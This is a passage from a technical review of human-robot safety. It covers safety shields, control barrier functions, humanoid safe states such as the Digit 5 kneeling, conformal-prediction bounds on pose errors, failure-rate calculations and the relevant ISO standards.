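| Allow gentle contact, but assume every contact could trap someone | 82.3% |
| Allow gentle contact and check for trapping | 92.6% |

A test on a real arm gave similar results, with 93.7% for the full method and 55.9% for the 2022 method. The full method does better because it uses more detailed information about the person and the surroundings, so it can also fail in more ways. For example, it needs a model of every fixed surface that could trap someone. If a colleague parks a heavy trolley next to the arm and the model doesn't include it, the shield will treat a trapped hand as free and, for a sharp edge, permit nearly nineteen times as much energy.

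The team also ran the arm into a force sensor, and no measurement exceeded its limit. But they entered the position of the supposed body part by hand. The tests confirm that the arm slows down enough when the shield has the right position, but they don't show that a camera would supply it.

The method also assumes that people don't actively move into the arm. If a hand swings at 1.6 m/s towards an arm moving at 0.48 m/s, they meet at more than four times the arm's own speed.

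### Control barrier functions

A *control barrier function* is another way to decide which movements are safe. Engineers define a quantity h that is positive when the robot is in a safe position, zero at the boundary and negative beyond it. They then allow only commands that satisfy

dh/dt ≥ −αh

The constant α sets how quickly the robot may approach the boundary. When the robot is far from the boundary, h is large and may fall quickly, but at the boundary h is zero and must not fall any further.

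Suppose an arm moves in a straight line towards a person who is standing still, and it has to stay at least 20 cm away. If d is the distance between them, then h = d − 0.2. The distance shrinks at the arm's speed v, so dh/dt = −v and the condition becomes

v ≤ α(d − 0.2)

With α = 2 per second, the arm may move at up to 1.0 m/s when it is 70 cm away and up to 0.6 m/s when it is 50 cm away. If the policy commands 1.0 m/s at 50 cm, the filter reduces the speed to 0.6 m/s, the closest value that satisfies the condition.

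A robot has only a measured distance. If that measurement can be too large by up to e, the filter has to subtract e from the margin:

v ≤ α(d_measured − e − 0.2)

The table uses an error of 15 cm, about the depth error of the most accurate body-detection software that Bricher and Müller tested.

| Measured distance | Speed limit if the filter ignores the error | Speed limit after subtracting 15 cm |
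|---|---|---|
| 1.20 m | 2.0 m/s | 1.7 m/s |
| 0.70 m | 1.0 m/s | 0.7 m/s |
| 0.50 m | 0.6 m/s | 0.3 m/s |
| 0.35 m | 0.3 m/s | 0 m/s |
| 0.20 m | 0 m/s | Back away at 0.3 m/s |

If the filter ignores the error, the arm may stop 5 cm from the person instead of 20 cm. With an error of 25 cm, the arm would touch the person at 0.1 m/s while the measured distance was still 25 cm.

If the person approaches at speed w, the limit drops to α(d − 0.2) − w, and any error in w must also be subtracted. For a person 70 cm away who approaches at 1.6 m/s, the limit is −0.6 m/s, so the arm has to back away. If a wall behind the arm prevents this, no command satisfies the condition, and the designers need another rule for that case.

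The example also assumes that the arm can change speed instantly. To follow the rule from 2.0 m/s, it would have to brake at 4 m/s², so designers must choose an α that suits the real brakes. SARA shield avoids this problem because it plans the whole stop in advance.

The error allowance e can be a fixed worst case or come from a prediction region that changes with the situation. *A survey on deep reinforcement learning for human-robot interaction* describes several systems that use such a region, including one that shrinks the margin when the forecast of a hand's movement is confident. Such a system works faster than one with a fixed margin, but a confident and wrong forecast removes the protection when it is needed.

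#### What filtering costs

*SAGE* (2026) measured the effect of a barrier filter on learned policies for robots that carry a payload together. The filter cut collisions from 127.5 to 1.9 per thousand time steps, but it also lowered the success rate from 67.3% to 59.3%. The policies had learned to move in ways that the filter kept changing. Additional training methods raised the success rate to 71.0% and cut collisions to 0.5 per thousand steps, without making the filter less strict. The remaining collisions are consistent with a guarantee that covers the filter's model of the movement, not the actual movement.

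These filters usually choose the command closest to the policy's. This can work badly over a longer period, because an arm that only slows down in front of a person may stay stuck there when it could have gone round. *FAITH* (2026) addresses this by training the task policy with the filter active, so that the policy learns which routes the filter will allow. The filter is also learned, because engineers can't easily write down a safety function for a humanoid with 29 joints, and it can make mistakes of its own. In a walking test, the robot kept 97% of the reward it earned without the filter and achieved a safety rate of 99.95%, which leaves one unsafe case in 2,000.

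### When the shield misses the person too

A shield computes the region each detected person could occupy and checks whether the arm's path enters it. It computes no region for a person it has not detected, so a movement that would hit that person can pass the check. Extra margin can't prevent this, because the shield has no position to add the margin to.

If the policy and the shield use the same detector, they miss the same people. If that detector misses someone in 1% of encounters, the shield adds no protection in those encounters, although it can still catch the policy's other mistakes. If the shield had its own detector with the same miss rate and independent errors, both detectors would miss the person in 0.01% of encounters.

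Real errors are seldom fully independent. If a tenth of each detector's misses have a cause that affects both, such as a shelf that blocks both views, they miss the person together in

0.1 × 0.01 + (0.9 × 0.01)² ≈ 0.11%

of encounters. That is eleven times the rate for independent errors, so reducing the shared causes matters more than improving either detector a little.

A second camera removes some shared causes of failure. It helps when dirt covers one lens, but not when both cameras feed a model that fails on people who are crouching. A second model can fail on the same people if its developers trained it on the same photographs. A laser scanner measures distance without having to recognise a body, but one mounted at ankle height can miss someone who leans over the bench from the other side.

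A policy and its safety layer can also fail together if they share a computer. *Multi-Link Safety Filtering for VLA Policies Around Moving Hazards* (2026) adds a shield to a vision-language-action model without retraining the model, and demonstrates it on a small physical arm with a tracked moving hazard. The policy and the shield run on one computing platform, which makes the system compact, but a power failure could disable both.

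Designers can also change what the shield does when information is missing. If someone disappears from the images, the shield can expand the region around their last known position at 2.0 m/s instead of deleting it. After 0.4 s, the region would extend a further 80 cm in every direction. The camera-based version of SARA shield does something similar for short gaps by reusing its earlier forecast, which covers ten images, or 0.4 s. But it assumes that exactly one person is present throughout and does not yet handle people entering or leaving the workspace, so it could fail to protect a second worker who walks in.

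#### Protection that needs no camera

*ContactRL* (2025) limits the kinetic energy of an arm that learns to make contact with people. In simulation, the learned policy alone could not guarantee safety once its movements included random variation. A shield therefore reduces the arm's speed whenever its kinetic energy, ½mv², would exceed a set value. This calculation uses the arm's own mass and speed, so the result is the same whether or not a camera has detected the person. The shield sometimes slows the arm's approach, though the paper describes the delay as minimal.

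A limit that works without information about the person has to suit the most vulnerable body part the arm could hit. The arm with an effective mass of 4.26 kg would have to stay below 0.23 m/s everywhere to meet the face limit. The common limit of 0.25 m/s, at which this arm carries 0.13 J, is slightly too fast for the face and far too fast for a sharp tool that could trap a hand. In the comparison of safety methods, an arm limited to 0.25 m/s completed only 38.5% of its path.

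Stopping on contact doesn't need a camera either, but *A General Safety Framework for Autonomous Manipulation in Human Environments* points out that such systems react too late to reduce the first impact much. They mainly limit how long and how hard the arm presses afterwards. A robot can use all these layers together, with the camera-based shield allowing higher speeds only while its data are reliable.

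### What a distance check leaves out

A geometric shield protects people from impact and trapping. It doesn't use information about how they feel, so a robot can pass every check while it frightens someone. For example, a care home resident may be afraid of a robot that stands a metre away, even though the robot has broken no distance rule.

A startled person may also violate the shield's assumptions by moving an arm faster than 2.0 m/s, which the shield's proof doesn't cover. Designers could assume a higher top speed for everyone. Assuming it only for people whose faces look frightened would be risky, because emotion recognisers often miss fear.

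SARA shield also doesn't account for what is in a cup. It treats the cup as part of the gripper's shape and uses the same energy limit whether or not the cup holds boiling water. The arm could stop 30 cm from a person and still spill the water on them.

The stop could cause the spill. Thumm and Althoff let their arm brake at up to 10 radians per second squared in an emergency, five times its normal limit. For a cup 70 cm from a single turning joint, that is 7 m/s². If the braking lasted long enough for the water to settle, the water's surface would tilt by about 35 degrees, compared with 8 degrees in normal braking. A nearly full cup would spill, and the shield would have caused a burn while preventing a low-speed bump.

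Engineers can write rules for known hazards, such as requiring a larger distance and gentler braking whenever the arm holds a hot drink. The arm then has to start braking earlier, and a person or a system has to identify the drink as hot. If a vision-language model does this and misses the hazard, the arm follows its ordinary rules. A more cautious design would treat every open container as hot unless a person confirms otherwise. The robot would carry cold water more slowly than necessary, but the model's failure to recognize a hot drink would no longer lead to a scald.

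### What is a safe state?

SARA shield relies on a state that the arm can always reach and that stays safe. For an arm fixed to a table, that state is a standstill with the brakes on. Stopping is not safe if the arm has already pinned someone's hand, so the arm also needs a way to release the pressure.

A wheeled base can usually stop without falling over, so whether stopping is safe depends more on where it stops. A robot that stops in a doorway may block an escape route. People may also be unable to avoid a stopped robot, as in the crowd simulations where pedestrians walked into stationary robots. A self-driving wheelchair that stops in the middle of a road may put its passenger in greater danger than before.

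A two-legged robot needs power to stay upright. The Digit 5, a humanoid from Agility Robotics, is about 1.81 m tall and weighs 129 kg, according to Türkiye Gazetesi's *İnsan yaklaşınca irkilen robot tanıtıldı*. A fall that lowered its centre of mass by 80 cm would release about 1,000 J. Only part of that energy would reach someone underneath, but the limit for a blunt contact with the chest is 1.6 J.

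An earlier Digit therefore has an emergency stop that keeps the motors powered until the robot has come to a gentle stop without falling, according to heise online's *Agility Robotics increases the safety of its humanoid robot Digit*. Automation World's *Agility Robotics' Digit Shows Promise in Line-Side Operations* describes the same function and lists a separate safety controller among the robot's features.

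This kind of stop makes the balance software part of the safety system, because the robot stays upright only if that software keeps working. If the software is a learned policy, the safety layer is no longer fully independent of learning. An arm's brakes, by contrast, hold it still even if its software fails.

#### A humanoid that kneels

Agility unveiled the Digit 5 on 15 September 2026. Claims Journal's *Agility Unveils Humanoid That Can Work Safely Alongside People* (2026) reports that earlier Digits had to work behind physical barriers, while the new model can stop or sit down when it detects someone nearby. It also signals with light and sound before it moves. Tangermann's *Scientists Create New Humanoid Robot That Flinches in Fear* (2026) describes a promotional video in which the robot drops to its knees when a person comes round a corner.

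Kneeling lowers the robot's centre of mass and widens its base, so it can presumably switch off its motors without toppling. Türkiye Gazetesi reports that the robot first slows down and then, if the person keeps approaching, stops, sits or switches off its motors. TecnoAndroid's *Digit 5 di Agility Robotics si accovaccia per evitare gli urti* adds that it may step aside or wait when the person is still some distance away.

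All of these responses depend on detecting a person. A robot maker quoted in McKinsey's *Meet your robotic coworker* says a humanoid must recognise an approaching person as human, "not a stone pillar", before it can power down parts of itself. If the Digit 5 mistakes a person for a pillar, it may not kneel at all. According to TecnoAndroid, Agility's chief technology officer told reporters that the robot uses several kinds of vision-based sensor but would not identify them. Outsiders therefore can't judge whether one blocked view could make them all fail.

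Kneeling also takes time. If it took 1.5 s, a person walking at 1.6 m/s would cover 2.4 m before the robot was down, so someone who came round a corner 1 m away would reach the robot while it was still moving.

The public evidence so far is company statements and a video. Claims Journal reports that Agility's robots have operated for more than 65,000 hours, but the earlier models worked behind barriers, so those hours are little evidence of how safely a Digit works next to people. Customers get early access in the first half of 2027, and Agility is still assembling its safety documentation.

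#### When every option is bad

When a humanoid can't reach a safe state, for example because someone has pushed it hard, *FAITH* selects the action with the lowest predicted peak harm. In the experiments, the robot kept its balance and stayed clear of the person after a light push. After a strong push, it gave up its balance and fell away from the person while protecting its head and hands. The researchers also demonstrated the policies on a real Unitree G1.

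These tests used boxes to represent the person, so the results concern how to fall once the person's position is known. A perception error could make the same behaviour dangerous. If the software detects a worker in front of the robot but misses a child behind it, the robot will fall onto the child when it falls away from the worker.

### Slowing down and asking for help

A robot can often slow down before it needs to stop. Halving an arm's speed cuts its kinetic energy and braking distance to a quarter.

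Slowing down can also protect people whom no sensor could have detected yet. Suppose a wheeled robot approaches a corner from which someone could step out 1.5 m ahead and walk towards it at 1.6 m/s. The robot needs 0.3 s to react and brakes at 1 m/s². At 1.0 m/s, the robot and the person would together cover 2.9 m before the robot stopped, so they would collide. To stop in time, the robot has to pass the corner at just under 0.5 m/s, so it needs a map or sensor that identifies the corner.

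Slowing a robot down doesn't correct its misreading of a person. An arm that has mistaken a person's reach for an offer will still go to the wrong place, but it will get there later. Asking the person can correct the mistake if there is time for an answer.

Suppose a robot estimates a probability p that a worker is offering it a tool. The penalty is 10 for reaching out by mistake, 1 for ignoring a real offer, and 0.5 for asking, because asking interrupts the work. The expected penalty is then 10(1 − p) for reaching, p for waiting and 0.5 for asking. The robot should wait if p is below 0.5, ask if p is between 0.5 and 0.95, and reach out if p is above 0.95. At p = 0.8, for example, the expected penalty is 2 for reaching, 0.8 for waiting and 0.5 for asking.

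The calculation depends on p being calibrated, because a robot that assigns 99% probability to a wrong label will not ask. Even when the robot does ask, it may misinterpret the reply, and if it asks too often, workers may start to answer "yes" without looking.

The robot should be in a safe state before it asks, because a reply can take several seconds. A robot arm can hold still at a distance while it waits. If nobody answers, or if the person has dementia and can't understand the question, the arm should stay there and call staff instead of treating silence as permission.

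## Can the error in perceiving people be bounded well enough to certify a robot?

A safety shield's proof holds only while the error in each measured position stays within a set allowance. Engineers can't derive the largest possible error of a neural network that processes camera images, because the network could in principle output any position for a wrist. But they can measure its errors on recordings and calculate how often a new error is likely to exceed a given size. This estimated rate suits machinery safety standards, which limit how often a dangerous failure may happen.

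In 2026, a research team brought this rate just under a limit that robots working beside people commonly have to meet. Their figure covers the joint positions of one person in simulated encounters, and it depends on assumptions that could easily fail on a working robot.

### Calibrating with 19 errors

*Conformal prediction* turns a list of past errors into a region that contains the truth at a chosen rate. Suppose a developer films 19 reaches and compares the software's wrist position with the true one from a motion-capture system. The errors, in centimetres and in order of size, are

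1, 1, 2, 2, 2, 3, 3, 3, 4, 4, 5, 5, 6, 6, 7, 8, 9, 11, 16

The developer wants to draw a sphere around each new estimate that contains the real wrist at least 90% of the time. Zhou, Zhang and Luo (2024), in *Safety-Critical Control with Uncertainty Quantification using Adaptive Conformal Prediction*, give the rule for choosing its radius. With d past errors and a permitted miss rate α, the radius is the error at position

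r = ⌈(d + 1)(1 − α)⌉

in the sorted list, where the brackets mean rounding up. Here r is 20 × 0.9 = 18, and the eighteenth error is 11 cm.

The rule works because the next reach is the same kind of reach as the other 19, so when all 20 errors are sorted by size, its error is equally likely to take any place. It is larger than 11 cm only if it takes one of the top two places, which happens at most 10% of the time. The argument doesn't require the errors to follow a bell curve, or anyone to understand how the software produces its estimates.

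Stricter promises need more data. For 95%, the position is 19 and the radius is 16 cm. For 99%, 20 × 0.99 rounds up to 20, but the list has no twentieth error, so 19 reaches are too few for a 99% promise. A miss rate of 1% needs at least 99 past errors, and one of 0.01% needs at least 9,999.

The 90% is an average over the sets of 19 errors the developer might have collected. About 8% of those sets would give a sphere that contains the wrist less than 80% of the time. The 90% is also an average over people, so the sphere could always contain the wrist for nine workers in ten and never for the tenth.

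### A sphere around every joint

Early applications of this method to human bodies allowed far too many misses for a safety system. *CHAMP* (2024) used a 10% miss rate for body poses, and *CUPS* (2024) extended the method to body shape in video. *SPARC* (Hossain, Teusch and Müller, 2026) draws 95% regions around forecasts of body movement, which allows a 5% miss rate. At 25 images a second, that is more than one miss per second, on average, for every coordinate of every joint.

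Thumm, Frei, Ni, Althoff and Pavone aimed for 0.01% in *Vision-Based Safe Human-Robot Collaboration with Uncertainty Guarantees*. In their system, a neural network finds 13 of the person's joints in each of two camera views and estimates how uncertain each position is. The software then combines the two views into 3D positions, each with its own uncertainty. The team's real arm uses a single depth-measuring camera instead. A second network takes the last 50 poses, covering two seconds, and forecasts the next ten, covering 0.4 s. For each joint in each future pose, it outputs a position and a *spread*, the expected size of the error.

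The team then computed

score = actual error / predicted spread

for every forecast in a calibration set and applied the sorting rule to these scores instead of to centimetres. This gives a multiplier for each joint and each time step, 130 in all. Suppose the multiplier for a wrist is 7. If the network predicts a spread of 3 cm for a wrist in plain view, the sphere has a radius of 21 cm. If a box hides the wrist and the spread rises to 8 cm, the radius becomes 56 cm. SARA shield joins neighbouring spheres to cover the limbs between them, and brakes the arm before it could enter the result.

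The table compares four ways of drawing the regions, using recordings from Human3.6M, a large motion-capture dataset. The worst-case method starts from a calibrated region around the last measured pose and expands it at 2.0 m/s in every direction.

| Method | Median volume | 95th percentile of volume | Joint positions missed | Bound on dangerous failures per hour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Worst-case motion | 0.686 m³ | 3.244 m³ | 0.0005% | 1.6 × 10⁻⁷ |
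| Calibrated, one multiplier for the whole forecast | 0.413 m³ | 6.352 m³ | 0.0001% | 1.9 × 10⁻⁸ |
| Calibrated, separate multipliers | 0.090 m³ | 0.651 m³ | 0.016% | 9.5 × 10⁻⁷ |
| Not calibrated | 0.011 m³ | 0.174 m³ | 0.68% | 1.6 × 10⁻² |

A sphere of 0.686 m³ has a radius of 55 cm, and one of 0.090 m³ has a radius of 28 cm. With separate multipliers, the arm can therefore work about twice as close to a joint as the worst-case method allows. In exchange, the regions miss 32 times as many joint positions, and the bound on dangerous failures is about six times as high. (The other figures published for the worst-case method give a bound of about 1.2 × 10⁻⁷, not 1.6 × 10⁻⁷, which would make the gap slightly larger.)

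Using one multiplier for the whole forecast gives the lowest failure figure and a smaller median volume than the worst-case method. But one region in twenty is larger than 6.35 m³, a sphere more than 1.1 m in radius, so the arm would sometimes stop for a person well out of reach.

The uncalibrated version relies on the network's own spread and assumes errors follow a bell curve. Under that assumption, it should miss 0.01% of joint positions, but it missed 68 times as many. Calibration roughly doubled the typical radius and cut the bound on dangerous failures by a factor of about 17,000.

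*Uncertainty Aware-Predictive Control Barrier Functions* (Busellato, Cunico and colleagues, 2025) reports a similar weakness in a network that forecasts hand movements one second ahead. The regions meant to contain the hand 90% and 95% of the time did so 90.7% and 94.3% of the time. But the 99% regions contained it only 97.6% of the time, so they missed it more than twice as often as they should have. A network can therefore be well calibrated for ordinary errors and still underestimate the rare, large errors that injure people.

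Calibration also has to be done in physical space, where collisions happen. Some forecasters convert each pose into a numerical code in an abstract *latent space* and predict the next codes instead of the next positions. *Uncertainty-aware Probabilistic 3D Human Motion Forecasting via Invertible Networks* (Ma, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) uses such a code because it makes the uncertainty easier to model. But a region that contains the right code 95% of the time may contain the right wrist position less often once the software converts it back into positions. *Vision-Based Safe Human-Robot Collaboration with Uncertainty Guarantees* cites a 2026 study by Ma, Li and Liang that calibrated in a latent space for 95% coverage. The regions contained only 79.3% of the actual poses, so they missed about four times as many as intended.

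### From missed joints to failures per hour

Machinery standards express reliability as *PFH_D*, the average probability of a dangerous failure per hour. Robots that work beside people commonly have to reach performance level d, which requires a PFH_D below 10⁻⁶.

A missed joint is dangerous only if the arm then touches the person, so Thumm and his co-authors multiplied three numbers:

PFH_D ≤ N × P(F) × P(D | F)

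- N is the number of checks per hour. The shield checks the arm's movement every 4 ms, which makes 900,000.
- P(F) is the probability that a forecast fails, which means that at least one of its 130 spheres doesn't contain the joint. The bound is 0.013.
- P(D | F) is the probability that, when a forecast has failed, the shield approves a movement that touches the person. The bound is about 8.1 × 10⁻¹¹, a value inferred here from the other published figures.

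The product is

900,000 × 0.013 × 8.1 × 10⁻¹¹ ≈ 9.5 × 10⁻⁷

or one dangerous failure in about 120 years of continuous operation. Without calibration, the bound would allow one every 62 hours.

The third factor comes from a simulation. The team took the failed forecasts from the test recordings and placed the person at random positions and angles within 10 m of an arm that was moving objects. They did this 265 billion times, and in four cases the arm touched the person during a movement that the shield had approved.

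Four contacts in 265 billion placements is a rate of 1.5 × 10⁻¹¹. The true rate could be higher, because chance strongly affects such a small count. To be 99.999% confident in the final figure, the team used a bound about five times the observed rate. By the same calculation, a fifth contact would have raised PFH_D to about 1.03 × 10⁻⁶, just over the limit. More simulated placements would narrow the gap between the bound and the observed rate.

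### What the figure assumes

The simulated person was in the arm's path for 2.3 minutes an hour. If the risk grows in proportion to that time, PFH_D passes the limit of 10⁻⁶ at about 2.4 minutes. For a worker who spends 20 minutes an hour in the arm's path, PFH_D would be about eight times the limit. Assembly work that makes a shared workspace worthwhile could easily involve that much time in the arm's path.

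All 436 failed forecasts came from recordings of one person, and each appeared in about 600 million placements. The multipliers came from half of the recordings of another person. The 99.999% confidence covers chance variation in these recordings and placements, but not how much the next worker may differ from the person in the test. The regions already missed 0.016% of joint positions instead of the intended 0.01%, though chance might account for some of the excess. The team lists a larger and more diverse set of movements as future work.

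The team also removed every movement faster than 2.0 m/s from the test, because the worst-case method assumes that nobody moves faster. Busellato and colleagues recorded hand speeds of up to 7.4 m/s. The same recordings include an acceleration of 256 m/s², about 26 times gravity, so the highest values may be tracking errors. Still, a person may exceed 2 m/s when startled, which is when an accurate forecast matters most.

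The bound covers how accurately the system locates a person it has found. The calculation leaves out collisions with a second worker because the system assumes only one person is present. The system also has a single chain of camera and software with no backup, so its failure rate alone can't qualify it for performance level d.

Finally, the simulated arm repeated one recorded movement. A policy trained by reinforcement could do worse with the same spheres. If its reward favours speed, it will tend to move close to people when the spheres are small, including when they are small by mistake. The failure rate for a fixed movement therefore doesn't carry over to a learned policy, and a developer would have to measure it again with the policy the robot will use.

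### Monitors for unfamiliar inputs

Calibration is valid only for inputs like those in the calibration set. An *out-of-distribution input* differs from them, such as a worker in a hooded coat when everyone in the recordings wore light clothing. On such inputs, the errors tend to grow faster than the network's predicted spread, so the spheres are too small.

The 2026 system has one monitor for images and another for sequences of poses. Each computes a score that is high when the network's output depends on internal settings that the training examples hardly constrained. The system rejects an input whose score exceeds a threshold. The team set the thresholds so that about 10% of familiar inputs would also score above them.

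These false alarms are a problem for a forecaster that needs 50 poses in a row. If the monitor rejected 5% of images at random, 92.3% of sequences would contain at least one rejected image. The system therefore fills each gap with the pose it forecast earlier for that moment. It accepts a new forecast only if the last three poses came from real images. Otherwise it continues with the previous forecast, which runs out after 0.4 s.

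In the test recordings, this reduced the share of unusable sequences from 16.6% to 12.6%, compared with requiring 50 accepted images. The average forecast error rose by only 1 mm, to 55 mm. If images were rejected at random, far more than 16.6% of sequences would be unusable, so the rejected images must come in clusters. A long cluster can outlast the 0.4 s forecast. The robot then has no valid region for the person and has to stop.

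New forecasts counted as valid in about 75% of cases. In the rest, the system must use an older forecast or stop, and the guarantee doesn't cover reused forecasts. The team argues that an old forecast based on familiar images is more likely to be right than a new one based on a strange image. This is reasonable for a fraction of a second, but nobody has bounded the error.

The team tested the monitors on easy cases. The image monitor gave a picture of a tiger a higher score than a picture of a person from the recordings 99.8% of the time. A worker half hidden behind a trolley is much harder to tell from the training examples. The motion monitor distinguished normal movements from poses in shuffled order 98.6% of the time. Discarding the inputs that the monitors flagged removed only 2 of the 436 failed forecasts, because almost all the failures happened on inputs that looked similar to the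 training examples.

Hossain and colleagues' system also scores how unfamiliar a movement is. Among the tenth of cases with the highest scores, the average forecast error was 1.79 times the overall average, and discarding those cases lowered the average error by about 9%. A robot could use such a score to decide when to slow down, but the score comes with no formal guarantee.

The image monitor takes 36 ms, more than half of the 2026 system's median run time of 66 ms. The camera delivers a new image every 40 ms, so the computer has to work on several images at once or skip some. The team has not yet established a guaranteed upper limit on the delay.

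### When the robot changes what people do

The sorting rule requires the new error to be *exchangeable* with the old ones, which means every order of the 20 errors is equally likely. A new worker, a new camera angle, or the robot itself can break this condition.

Suppose the 19 reaches came from people who worked beside a stationary arm, and the 11 cm sphere contained the wrist 90% of the time. The developer then lets the arm move right up to the edge of the sphere. In 20% of reaches, the arm now startles the person, and a startled movement takes the wrist out of the sphere 60% of the time. The overall miss rate becomes

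0.2 × 0.6 + 0.8 × 0.1 = 20%

which is twice the promised rate. More than half of these misses happen when the arm has just startled someone, and therefore when it is close to them.

Yu argues in *A survey on deep reinforcement learning for human-robot interaction* that any robot whose actions affect a person's next movement breaks exchangeability. The failure figures of the 2026 system can't reflect this effect, because the team added the simulated arm after recording the person, who was therefore not reacting to it.

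One remedy Yu proposes is to collect the calibration data while the robot moves at random, so that the data include people's responses to many different movements. The random movements have to be safe, so the robot needs a working safety filter before it can collect the data to calibrate one. A finished policy will choose some movements far more often than a random one, so the developer would have to weight the data accordingly. If the policy keeps learning, the weights will go out of date.

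A guarantee for a single moment is also much weaker when the robot needs it to hold throughout a movement. If a movement has ten steps, and the region predicted at each step has a 5% chance of being wrong, the simplest calculation guarantees only a 50% chance that all ten regions are right. Yu therefore favours methods whose guarantees hold at all times at once, but knows of no one who has tried to base a robot's stability guarantee on them in work with people.

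### Adjusting the margin during use

*Adaptive conformal prediction* doesn't need exchangeability. It corrects the region after each step:

αₖ₊₁ = αₖ + δ(α − eₖ)

Here α is the miss rate the designer wants, αₖ is the rate the system uses to choose the region at step k, and δ sets how fast αₖ adapts. The value of eₖ is 1 after a miss and 0 otherwise. With α = 0.1 and δ = 0.05, a miss lowers αₖ by 0.045, which enlarges the region. Each step without a miss raises αₖ by 0.005, which shrinks the region. Nine successes therefore cancel one miss, and over a long period about 10% of the regions miss.

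The guarantee applies only to the average miss rate over time. After 90 steps without a miss, αₖ would have risen from 0.10 to 0.55, so the region would be just large enough to contain the smallest 45% of past errors. At 25 images a second, this takes less than four seconds. If a worker stood still for that long and then suddenly reached out, the robot arm would be keeping only a very small margin. If the next ten steps were all misses, the average over the 100 steps would still be 10%.

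Adaptive methods can correct bad forecasts but not a consistent perception error, because a robot can compare its forecast of a wrist's position only with what the camera later reports, not with the true position. If a loose sleeve always shifts the reported wrist by 10 cm, the forecast and the later report agree, so the region never grows to cover the error.

Several teams have used calibrated margins in control barrier functions, which slow a robot as it approaches the edge of a safe set. Zhou and colleagues sort the errors in the barrier condition from past steps and subtract the appropriate value from the condition before choosing the next command. They tested this on simulated robots with unpredictable motion, but without people. *Safety-Critical Control under Uncertainty via Adaptive Conformal Quantile Prediction Intervals* (2026) continues this line of work.

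#### Crowds in simulation

*Safe Probabilistic Planning for Human-Robot Interaction using Conformal Risk Control* (Gonzales, Mizuta and colleagues, 2026) limits the average amount by which the error exceeds the margin, instead of how often it does. The calculation gives more weight to recent steps because data from a moving robot aren't exchangeable. A small neural network predicts the margin for each situation. The team tested the method with one simulated person who approached the robot head-on, and with crowds whose movements came from a model trained on real pedestrians.

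| Method | Collisions, one person | Goal reached, one person | Collisions, crowd | Safety rule broken, crowd | Goal reached, crowd |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain barrier | 16% | 100% | 38.8% | 81.4% | 96.4% |
| Fixed calibrated margin | 0% | 14% | 10.2% | 49.0% | 31.6% |
| Adjustable calibrated margin | 2% | 78% | 3.0% | 53.2% | 84.8% |

The adjustable margin prevented most of the collisions and still let the robot reach its goal in most runs. But the robot broke its safety rule of staying at least a metre from everyone far more often than readers would expect from the word "guarantee".

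The guarantee applies to a single step of 0.1 s, not a whole run. Even if each step were 99% safe, a run of 80 independent steps would have a 55% chance of at least one violation. The guarantee also includes a term for how far the data depart from exchangeability, and Gonzales and colleagues describe this term as difficult to compute and probably small. The network that predicts the margin can also make errors, and the crowd model is based on real pedestrians who had no robot among them.

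#### A hand and a real arm

Busellato and colleagues' system tracks a person's hand with an infrared sensor, forecasts its motion, and keeps the robot arm farther away when the forecast is uncertain. The system sets this margin directly from the spread of the forecasting network's predictions, without conformal calibration, although Yu's survey groups it with the conformal methods.

In three runs with one operator, the arm came too close an average of 2 times per run, compared with 34.3 when it used forecasts without uncertainty and 94.3 with a plain barrier. It also finished the task slightly sooner than with either alternative. The operator repeated a prescribed movement, so the comparison doesn't show how the arm would respond to an unexpected one.

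The designers capped the extra margin at the normal minimum distance so that an overestimated spread can't push the arm farther and farther away. But once the margin reaches that cap, it stops growing, however uncertain the forecast is. The controller can also relax its distance rules slightly if it can't find a command that satisfies them, which keeps the arm moving but weakens the mathematical guarantee.

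### Could the same bounds cover emotion and activity labels?

Conformal prediction can also produce a set of labels that contains the right one at a chosen rate. Suppose an activity recogniser assigns a probability of 0.55 to "offering a part", 0.40 to "reaching past" and 0.05 to "adjusting a sleeve". If calibration sets the cut-off at 0.10, the set contains "offering a part" and "reaching past". The robot can then choose an action that is safe in both cases, such as holding still until the set shrinks to one label.

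The guarantee is meaningful for activities because a recording can later show whether, for example, the person let go of the part. Annotators may disagree about when a reach began, but usually not about whether it happened. The limits described for joint positions still apply. People reach differently when a robot arm is coming towards them, and an activity missing from the list of activities can't be in the set.

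For emotions, the guarantee depends on what counts as the right label. The pose and motion studies could compare each estimate with a measured position, but a developer calibrating an emotion recogniser has to rely on human raters' judgements or posed expressions. With raters' judgements, a 95% guarantee means that the set contains the raters' label 95% of the time. If that label matches what the person feels 70% of the time, the set is guaranteed to contain the real emotion only 65% of the time. Psychologists dispute how well faces reveal feelings, so nobody can supply a reliable figure to replace the 70%.

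Even the guarantee that the sets include the raters' label may fail for older people if the developer calibrated on young adults, as Wang's tests of emotion recognisers suggest. A low overall miss rate can also conceal frequent misses of the label that matters. If fear is rare, the sets could leave it out almost every time it occurs and still meet a 95% target.

To limit missed fear to 1%, a developer would have to calibrate on at least 99 examples, all of frightened people. A limit of 0.01%, like the one for joint positions, would need at least 9,999. Researchers can't ethically frighten that many people with a robot, and posed fear may look quite different from real fear.

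It is more practical to bound the error in predicting an event that a sensor can confirm, such as whether the person will pull their hand away within the next second. Such a bound could help prevent collisions with startled people, but it wouldn't protect a resident who sits still despite being afraid of the robot.

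## What do standards and law demand, and can a learned system meet them?

A manufacturer can already get a robot arm controlled by a learned policy certified, as long as a simpler device keeps people safe whatever the policy does. Certifying the learned part itself is much harder. The camera-based system of 2026 had a calculated failure rate just under the usual limit, but a low failure rate is only one of several requirements.

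Safety standards are voluntary, but manufacturers can rarely ignore them. Companies have little choice but to comply once customers or regulators ask for certification, says Carole Franklin, who directs standards development at the American trade association A3, in ZDNet Korea's *휴머노이드 안전기준 만든다"…ISO 국제표준 논의 본격화* (2026).

### Which standard covers which robot?

| Standard | What it covers | Status |
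|---|---|---|
| ISO 10218, parts 1 and 2 | Industrial robots and the workplaces built around them | Current edition 2025 |
| ISO/TS 15066 | Industrial robots that share space with people | 2016; the 2025 edition of ISO 10218 incorporates its content |
| ISO 13482 | Personal care robots; the new edition covers service robots more broadly | 2014 edition; a final draft of its replacement was awaiting approval in June 2026 |
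| ISO 13849-1 | Safety functions in the control systems of any machine | Current edition 2023 |
| ISO 25785-1 | Industrial robots that must actively balance | Committee draft in June 2026 |

Which standard applies to a robot depends on where it works as well as on its design. ISO (2025) excludes healthcare robots, consumer products and service robots in places open to the public from ISO 10218-1. The same arm could therefore come under ISO 10218 in a factory and ISO 13482 in a care home. According to ISO, the new edition of ISO 13482 will cover personal and commercial service robots and set requirements for physical contact with people.

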